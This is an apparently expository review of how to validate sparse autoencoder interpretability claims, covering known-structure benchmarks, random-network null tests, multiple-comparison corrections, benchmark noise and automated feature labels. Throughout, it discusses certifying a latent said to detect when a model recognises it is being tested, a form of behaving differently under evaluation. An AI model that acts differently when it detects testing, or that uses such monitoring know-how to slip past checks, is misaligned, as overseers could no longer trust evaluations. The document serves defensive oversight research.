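Researchers can build a network whose parts they know instead of generating activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each processing block to fire at once. Each block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure an SAE is supposed to find. They gave an SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, but the decoder direction closest to each true vector had an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input rather than from the output itself, reached 0.709.

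The list of vectors in this model is certain, but their meanings are not. The researchers had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict when each neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tool that passes on this model can recover the units of a network that has learned from real text. But this network was designed to keep its units separate. An ordinary language model superposes its features, so they could be harder to recover.

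With compiled networks, the computation is what is known for certain instead. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, into a working transformer. Since the program is known, an investigator can check whether an interpretability method finds it. But compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 networks trained to implement the circuits of Tracr programs, plus one for a simplified language task. The training intervenes on the network by copying an internal value from its run on one input into its run on another. The network's output has to change when the program's output would, and stay the same when the intervention affects only parts outside the circuit. On validation data, all the networks met both requirements 100% of the time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations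 Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists a further 121 RASP programs, which GPT-4 generated.

A method that passes on these networks can find a known mechanism in a small network doing an artificial task. This is useful evidence for a tool that certifies claims about mechanism, but it is less useful for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench does not directly apply to SAEs, since it supplies circuits to find rather than a dictionary of features.

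### Board games and a known circuit

Board games allow tests on networks that nobody designed to be interpretable. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two models that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board from both models' activations, so the models very probably keep track of the board. Researchers can work out what is on every square from the moves, so they know the right answers.

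The researchers defined two scores. For coverage, they took each property on a list, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the highest F1 any latent achieved for it, and averaged these values. For board reconstruction, they found latents that were at least 95% precise for some property on 1,000 games. They then predicted the boards of 1,000 other games by marking a property as present whenever any of its latents fired, and computed F1 for the whole board.

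| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores matters for anyone who plans to monitor a single latent. Many latents probably respond to particular arrangements of pieces, so each is reliable when it fires but does not fire on many other boards with the same knight on f3. The latents recover most of the board only in combination. A developer who monitors only L could miss cases of test recognition that a group of latents would have caught.

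A high score would show that an SAE captures the listed properties in that model and at that layer. The researchers wrote the list themselves and warn that it may leave out things the model represents. A low score is easier to interpret, because the probes show that the information was in the model.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) applied the idea to ordinary language, using a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Each prompt is described by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the repeated name is John" is the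 average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average approximates its activation.

They then had to show that this dictionary was good enough to serve as a reference. To change "John" to another name inside the model, they subtracted one vector and added another. For each of the three attributes, more than 80% of such edits produced the same prediction as substituting the real activation from the changed prompt.

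SAEs did worse. Those trained on prompts for the task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, but only by changing more latents. Edits using SAEs trained on general web text often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may exist.

They also found a failure that could lead an inspector to wrongly conclude that a model has no problem. One part of the model represented both the repeated and the non-repeated name, and both affected the answer about equally, but the vectors for the non-repeated name were somewhat larger. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned latents for many of the non-repeated names but few of the repeated ones. Evidently, an SAE can miss a concept when another concept that matters just as much has larger vectors.

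If an SAE matched the supervised dictionary, that would show it can represent and edit these attributes in this circuit. The method requires someone to have already identified the relevant attributes, and nobody has done that for test recognition. Researchers can partly fill this gap by planting a misbehaviour in a model, but such models mostly test whether investigators can find the problem.

### A validation protocol from neutrino physics

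Scientific models have the advantage that measurements or simulations can supply labels. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that works out the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on simulated events and developed a strict protocol for deciding which latents to name.

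They divided a million events into five separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidate latents, validating them, and testing their effects. This kept them from confirming a label on the same data that had suggested it. They chose the SAE's settings without looking at physics labels and fixed all thresholds before evaluation.

A candidate latent first had to predict its concept on the validation set. The researchers then tested selectivity by comparing events with and without the concept that were alike in five other respects, such as total charge and the number of light pulses. The best latent, whose concept was bright events with little noise, had an AUC of 0.91 before this matching and 0.79 after it, so part of its apparent success came from related variables. For the third test, they removed or overwrote the latent's activation and compared the effect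 with that of changing other latents that fired about as often. They also repeated the analysis on SAEs trained with other seeds.

Only three latents in the main SAE passed the prediction and selectivity tests. A counterpart of the best one appeared with all four seeds and met every validation criterion with three of them. The latent for noisy events passed only in the original SAE. None of the three latents made a real difference to the predicted direction, but the best one did affect a second output, which estimates the size of the error.

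Passing the first two tests shows that a latent tracks a property of the event and not just the variables used for matching. It doesn't show that the latent is the model's own variable for the property, because the researchers defined most concepts from detector measurements and used the simulator's true directions mainly as controls, and neither source lists what the model represents. Failing to find a latent for a property is also weak evidence that the model's activations lack that information. No single latent passed as a predictor of the size of the model's error, yet a linear probe on the same activations predicted it with an AUC of 0.925.

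The protocol would also work for latent L wherever a certifier has labels. In the reasoning problems of Donnelly and colleagues, the first word of a prompt almost determined whether the model marked the prompt as a test, so the certifier would compare marked and unmarked prompts that start with the same word. A latent that only detected "Answer" would then do no better than chance.

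## Testing against random networks and random dictionaries

A null test runs an interpretability method on something that lacks the structure the method is meant to find. If the method seems to find the structure anyway, its results on a real model are weak evidence. Unlike a test on artificial data, a null test can use the developer's own model, SAE and transcripts, with one part randomised.

### The dead salmon and the problem of many tests

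In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed photographs to a dead salmon as a null test of brain imaging. A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately for a difference between photographs and rest. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about 130 voxels should pass by chance. In the salmon, the analysis found one active cluster in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column. Neither remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Of the 260 relevant articles they counted in *NeuroImage* from 2008, about a quarter had made no such correction.

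Screening the latents of an SAE can lead to the same mistake. With 16,384 latents and a 5% threshold, about 819 will pass by chance even if none is linked to test recognition. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here, and keeps the chance of even one false pass at 5% or less. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, keeping the share of passes that are false to at most 5% on average. This is enough for listing candidates to investigate, but certifying a particular latent needs the stricter guarantee.

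The latent L in the developer's safety report is probably the winner of such a search, and winners look good by luck. Suppose the developer has 40 transcripts, half of them marked as cases of test recognition, and picks the latent with the highest AUC. If the 16,384 latents vary independently and none has anything to do with recognition, the winner's AUC will still be about 0.86. A certifier can allow for this by shuffling the marks among the transcripts, repeating the whole search, and recording the new winner's AUC. After B such runs, the p-value that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends is

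p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real run) / (B + 1)

Twenty null runs are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The test compares the best-scoring latent from the real run with the best-scoring latent from each null run, so the p-value needs no further correction for the number of latents.

### Choosing what to randomise

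Correcting for the number of tests removes only the errors due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes results that are far better than chance but no better than a random network would give. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their results at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of this information for a probe to use.

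In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the way Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents their names. Probes trained on the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location. Probes explained 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers, and slightly more than with the embeddings alone after the trained layers. A certifier who compared these probes only with guessing would credit the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

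The formula for p works with any kind of null, but each kind tests a different rival explanation.

| What the certifier randomises | What a tie with the real run would suggest |
|---|---|
| The labels on the transcripts | The latent matches the labels by luck |
| All the model's weights | The score reflects the text or the architecture, and not what the model learned |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
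| The directions the SAE writes | The score does not depend on learned directions |
| The directions along which the SAE reads | The score does not depend on learned rules for firing |

Whatever the certifier randomizes, they have to rerun every later step. If they randomize the model's weights, for example, the null run requires a new SAE, new labels and a new search for the best latent. Shuffling transcript labels takes almost no work by comparison.

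### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomised copy. The first had entirely random weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second kept the trained embeddings but randomised the other weights, and the third was the model before training. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that had activated the latent.

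In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too. Label scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

One possible reason is that text is sparse before any model processes it, since each passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ cᵢ fᵢ, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = Σ cᵢ (W fᵢ). The directions change, but the number of terms and their strengths do not, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

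The latents from random networks were mostly simple. One fired on the word "small", another on "tasks", and a third on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents that fired on many different tokens still had accurate labels. In random models, latents with a wider spread tended to have worse labels.

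Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score doesn't show that the SAE has found learned computations. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. They tested one family of models, and in the smaller ones the random versions had lower label scores. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found that label scores distinguished trained models from random ones. In the chess and Othello experiments, SAEs on random models recovered almost nothing of the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that meaning corresponds to sparse structure in language but need not do so in board games. A random network is therefore a demanding null for properties that can be detected from single words, but a weak one for properties that a model has to compute. If L fires only on the word "test", a random network could probably supply an equally good latent. The certifier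 should therefore include transcripts that suggest a test without using any of the obvious words.

Scores from trained and random models are not always comparable. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark in which random models scored higher than trained ones on a test of removing a concept from the activations. The score was relative to how accurately probes could detect the concept in the same model before removal, and that accuracy was much lower in the random models.

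### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that latents write stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
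- In the frozen encoder, the directions along which latents read stay random. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these on explained variance and three other scores. The label score is a language model's accuracy at using a latent's label to predict which passages activate it. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the latent most strongly associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. For the causal editing score, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving everything else unchanged.

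At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted version for each score reached 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table below gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 latents firing per token, over three runs.

| SAE | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: variance explained | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
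|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

No restricted version equals the trained SAE on every measure. On Gemma, the frozen decoder comes close on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two SAE designs, three layers and several kinds of random starting point. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence that there is no gap. It is therefore too strong to say that the restricted versions match the trained SAE overall.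 Still, the gaps on probing are small for a score meant to show whether training found meaningful latents.

### How much the soft-frozen decoder can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder produces the closest ties, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The SAE has 73,728 latents, so for any given feature the closest of them starts with a similarity of roughly √(2 ln 73,728 / 2304), which is close to 0.1. This corresponds to an angle of about 84°. A similarity of 0.8 to the starting point allows the latent to turn by 37°, so it can end up 47° from the feature, with a similarity of

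0.1 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68

A latent limited to a cosine similarity of 0.68 can't reproduce the feature's direction, and would fail the 0.8 criterion that Korznikov and colleagues used on their synthetic data. But its similarity to the feature has still risen most of the way from a random latent's to a perfect match. Even a latent that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, and infer that the SAE must succeed through tiny adjustments to random directions. The calculation does rule out close alignment, but the adjustments needn't be tiny, because each latent can turn by up to 37°.

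They also tried tighter limits on the Gemma SAE. For each limit, the table adds the highest possible similarity to a feature, calculated as above. The restricted SAEs in this table all started from uniformly random directions, so the fully frozen one differs slightly from the frozen decoder in the previous table.

| Required similarity to the start | Best possible similarity to a feature | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
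|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions turn by just 18° (second row) raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Learned directions therefore matter for editing, although most of the benefit comes from a small part of the learning. The limit on turning hardly affects probing. As with the many brain regions tested in the salmon study, there are so many latents (73,728) that some will correlate with almost any concept.

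### What a tie is evidence against

If a random baseline scores as well as the real SAE, the score can't support the claim that the SAE learned something, though the claim may still be true. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also treats such ties as a reason to audit the scores.

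On Llama, the editing score barely distinguishes a useless SAE from a good one. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. This is probably because half the score is for leaving everything else unchanged, which an edit that does nothing achieves. A certifier would therefore learn very little from a tie on this score.

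Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on a different test, in which researchers used a few latents to control the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. So some tasks depend on the directions an SAE learns.

A tie also means little if the null keeps the trained part of the SAE that the claim is about. A label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have trained encoders, so it isn't surprising that their latents get good labels. The frozen encoder is a more relevant null, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Similarly, in *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the results of clinical trials, concept names passed a check for 46% of the selected SAE latents but only 20% of the selected random directions.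 To check a claim that L fires when a model recognises a test, the certifier should therefore randomise the encoder. The frozen decoder is a better null for a claim about the effect of strengthening or removing L.

### A null that comes with a proof

A certifier can sometimes design inputs for which a rival explanation predicts a result of exactly zero. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) tests whether video models represent motion. A feature that seems to track leftward motion might only respond to an object's position, which also changes as the object moves.

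They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background and drew its starting position at random from an area larger than the screen, so the ball is equally likely to be at any point on the screen in every frame, however it moves. A feature that responds only to position therefore has the same expected activation in every frame, and its expected covariance with speed or any other property of the motion is zero. If the average covariance over the videos differs significantly from zero, the feature must respond to more than position.

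The test found motion-related features in three video models and none in DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately and so cannot represent motion. The guarantee applies to the expected covariance, so the significance test can still be wrong with a finite number of videos, and anyone testing many features has to correct for multiple comparisons. Passing the test also doesn't show which property of the motion a feature represents. Li and colleagues got mixed results when they compared how removing flagged and unflagged SAE latents affected the models' recognition of actions.

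Comparing L's activity only on prompts with the same opening word uses the same idea, since it rules out the explanation that L merely detects that word. But the certifier has to think of each rival explanation in advance, and ordinary language allows many more of them than a ball on a grey screen does.

### Latents that pass every null

A method can reject every null and still accept latents that don't do what their labels suggest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used separate text for training the SAEs, labelling the latents and testing the latents' effects. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired, and accepted the latent if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

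For each of the four SAEs, they tried this rule on a random direction, a real latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that almost never fired. The rule rejected all 16 nulls. They then took the 150 latents with the most over-represented tokens from each SAE and subtracted each latent's contribution from the model's activations. A latent passed if this damaged predictions of its token significantly more than other predictions:

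S = (rise in loss on the token − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error > 1.96

The loss on the token also had to rise. Of the 405 latents that the researchers could evaluate, 45% passed, compared with only 0.5% of latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had other labels. Over-representation is therefore a useful sign of a specific effect, but more than half of the accepted latents did not show one.

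The nulls were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the real latents that some of them came from scored at least 137. The noisy copies had lost nearly all of the original signal, so they did not test whether the rule could reject a close imitation. There were also only 16 nulls. Even if they were independent draws from all possible nulls, a rule that wrongly accepts 17% of nulls would have a 5% chance of rejecting all 16.

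A latent that has an effect can still fail a removal test if the test is insensitive. The researchers checked for this with positive controls, which were directions calculated from the model's gradients to influence the token in question. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the controls, and 40% of the accepted latents passed. In Pythia-410M, the controls often failed. At layer 8, removing the calculated direction damaged the prediction of the token less than it damaged other predictions in 93% of cases, so failures by latents at that layer are hard to interpret. The researchers also switched latents on where they were normally silent, which supported 65% of the 405 latents. Neither removing latents nor switching them on supported 30%.

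The researchers fixed their plan before the first controlled run but revised several parts after seeing its result. In that run, 46% of the accepted latents and 7% of the comparison latents passed. The rate for accepted latents barely changed after the revisions, so it probably does not depend on them, but the later near-zero rate for comparison latents partly does.

Another 191 of the 600 selected latents had labels that appeared too rarely in the last portion of text to be tested. Of these, 118 shared the label "send", the ending of the name "Townsend" in a single article. If the text for labelling and the text for testing had both come from that article, these latents could have looked like 118 separate successes.

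## Checking the scores and the feature labels

An SAE's score can beat every random baseline and still be an unreliable measurement. It may change when somebody repeats the evaluation, or fail to rise when the SAE improves. Feature labels need the same scrutiny, because one language model usually writes them and another grades them.

### Six scores and five requirements

SAEBench is the standard public suite of scores for comparing SAEs. David Chanin, who helped create it, audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*.

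| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Pick the few latents that best predict a property, such as a text being in French, and train a classifier on those latents alone. The score is its accuracy, using 5 datasets. |
| sae-probes | The same test on 113 datasets, with more careful training of the classifier. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier to recognise a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together, then remove the latents most associated with gender. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to this bias that comes back. |
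| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train one classifier for each of four professions, then remove the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the other three do on average. |
| Automated labels | A language model labels 1,000 latents, and another uses the labels to predict when the latents fire. The score is how often it is right. |
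| RAVEL | Edit latents to change one attribute, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. |

Chanin sets five requirements for a score. It should rise with an SAE's true quality where that quality is known, and it should rise as an SAE trains. Evaluating the same SAE twice should give the same result. Differences between SAEs should be much larger than the score's fluctuations. Settings that ought to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents to remove, shouldn't change which SAE scores best. No single experiment can check all five, so he evaluated one SAE repeatedly, trained others on artificial data with known features, and tracked a third group during training.

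### The smallest reliable difference

For the first experiment, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and changed only the seed. If a score has standard deviation σ from run to run, the difference between two SAEs, with one run each, has standard deviation σ√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate s of σ, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% confidence grows to 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

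2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For automated labels, s is 0.004 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.84 and another 0.85 on a single run each, the 0.01 difference is too small to justify preferring the second.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
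| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. RAVEL's combined score looks very steady, but it averages two noisy scores, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other attributes alone. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so for the average to stay steady, one must fall by about as much as the other rises. A certifier who cares about side effects should check the second score separately and disregard differences in it below about 0.07.

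With three runs of each SAE, the threshold from Chanin's formula falls to 2.27 s, or about 0.009 for automated labels. (He states 1.6 s, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The noise also varied by up to a factor of two across the four SAEs he tried, so a certifier should measure it on the SAE in question. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between the label scores of a fully trained SAE and the best partly random one. That gap is small, but it exceeds the standard of 0.016, so it is probably more than scoring noise.

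### Whether better sparse autoencoders score higher

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. In the second experiment, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores with how well they recovered its known features. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common features and always fired correctly. When the usual ten latents were removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. When 500 were removed, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower (correlation −0.64 with MCC). TPP at its usual setting had practically no correlation with MCC (−0.03) and a negative correlation with F1 (−0.69).

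Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of task. But it does little to distinguish good SAEs from each other. On tasks about single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Automated labels and RAVEL both need concepts that people can put into words. Artificial features don't correspond to such concepts, so Chanin couldn't test either of them this way. This audit therefore doesn't show whether SAEs with better label scores have recovered more of the true features.

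The third experiment followed SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training, which would imply that the SAEs were getting worse. Even at its usual setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends that people stop using either score.

He then trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, using three seeds for each, and evaluated them at nine points in training. For each of 34 metrics (counting different settings of a score separately), he calculated what share of the variation came from the choice of variant rather than the seed or the point in training. Only seven metrics had a share above 20%, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent,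 sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's combined score. The metric for automated labels had a share of 16%, which Chanin treats as weak evidence of a real difference.

The variants may also have been about equally good at finding features, in which case a score shouldn't separate them. The reconstruction metrics ranked them in the same order with every seed, but the synthetic tests showed that an SAE can reconstruct well while recovering few features. Either way, a developer who chooses between similar SAEs from one run of SAEBench may pick one that scored higher only because of its random seed.

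Chanin also damaged a trained SAE by shuffling the directions its latents write. SCR and TPP dropped to about zero, and RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The label score stayed at 0.790, so a certificate based on label scores can't cover what happens when someone strengthens or removes a latent. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to fire as many latents as the trained one, still scored 0.694 on labels. The trained SAE scored only about 0.10 higher, so a difference of 0.016 is about a sixth of the useful range.

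### How a latent gets its label and score

The usual procedure has four steps. The details here come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

1. Collect examples. Run the SAE over a large body of text and record the passages on which each latent fires. On ten million tokens, about 15% of the latents in one large SAE never fired, so they could not get a label at all.
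2. Write a label. Show a language model 40 of the passages, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Predict firing on new text. Give the label, without the earlier examples, to a second language model and ask when the latent will fire.
4. Score the label by comparing the predictions with the latent's actual activity.

The third step comes in several forms. In detection, the model receives whole passages and picks out those on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection and fuzzing together. A label that names the right words but ignores their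 context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The examples chosen in the second step affect the kind of mistake the label contains. When the language model was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it tended to write precise labels that failed on passages with weaker ones. When it was given an equal number from each level of activation strength, its labels could be too broad to be useful. A random sample covered more of the latent's behaviour, but sometimes covered the strongest activations less well.

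### A label that is too broad

The study by Paulo and colleagues includes an example of a latent for the tight end, a position in American football. Suppose the latent fires on every passage about tight ends and on nothing else, but the language model labels it "American football". A certifier tests this label on 100 passages where the latent fires and 100 random ones, one of which is about football. In a second test, the certifier replaces the random passages with passages about other football positions.

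| Test passages | Latent fires on | "Tight ends" predicts | "American football" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about tight ends | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 about other positions | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On the first test, the broad label is right 99.5% of the time, so it looks almost as good as the correct label. On the second test, it is right half the time, no better than guessing. Random text is a poor source of counterexamples because it is rarely close to any particular topic.

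*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes a search for better counterexamples, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent, and reports that these falsify labels more effectively. The researchers also write each label as several components, so that it can describe a latent with more than one meaning, and refine it over several rounds with a branching search. They report that both changes improved the labels. A certifier who revises a label this way should set aside some of the close counterexamples for a final test.

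The same weakness could hide a bad label for latent L in the developer's safety report. If L fires on multiple-choice questions, the label "recognises a test" will still pass a comparison with random web pages. The comparison should therefore also include tests of the model that don't look like quizzes, along with quizzes used for other purposes.

Some latents get poor labels because the procedure labels them by the texts on which they fire rather than by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words about reputation. That effect is easy to describe, but the latent's detection score was only 0.6 because no simple description covers the texts on which it fires.

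### How far the procedure moves the score

Two teams could follow the same four steps on the same latent and get different scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores differ by varying the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the label, and the wording of the label. They tested SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents in most experiments. Besides detection, fuzzing and simulation, they used a score called purity, which is high if the latent fires most strongly on passages that fit the label.

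Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time. At 0, two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for two different latents. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table lists the Pythia result first and the Apertus result second.

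| What changes | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Body of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label makes little difference to the detection and simulation scores, as it should. The first row, which shows the effect of drawing different examples from the same text, is much more worrying. The choice of examples is arbitrary, yet it changes the scores so much that they hardly identify good latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, which with 250 latents is an average of 0.4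 out of ten.

Low values in the second row partly reflect real differences between datasets, since a latent for computer code may rarely activate on Wikipedia. But the scores also differed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less plausible explanation. An ICC can also be low because the latents in the sample are all about equally good, which leaves little real difference to detect.

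Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these four choices together account for more variation than the design of the SAE, on every score and for both models. The comparison favours this conclusion because it sets the total of four sources against one. In some cases, though, a single source outweighs the design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The researchers always used the same model to mark the labels and looked at one layer of each language model, so they may have missed other sources.

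Chanin's finding that label scores are steady to within 0.016 is compatible with these results, because he averaged over 1,000 latents and most of the errors cancelled out. When he rescored the same 1,000 latents, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for one latent is about √1000 times as large, or 0.06. Average scores were also fairly steady in the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, where mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. Average scores can be used to compare SAEs, but a certificate for L requires repeated measurements of L itself.

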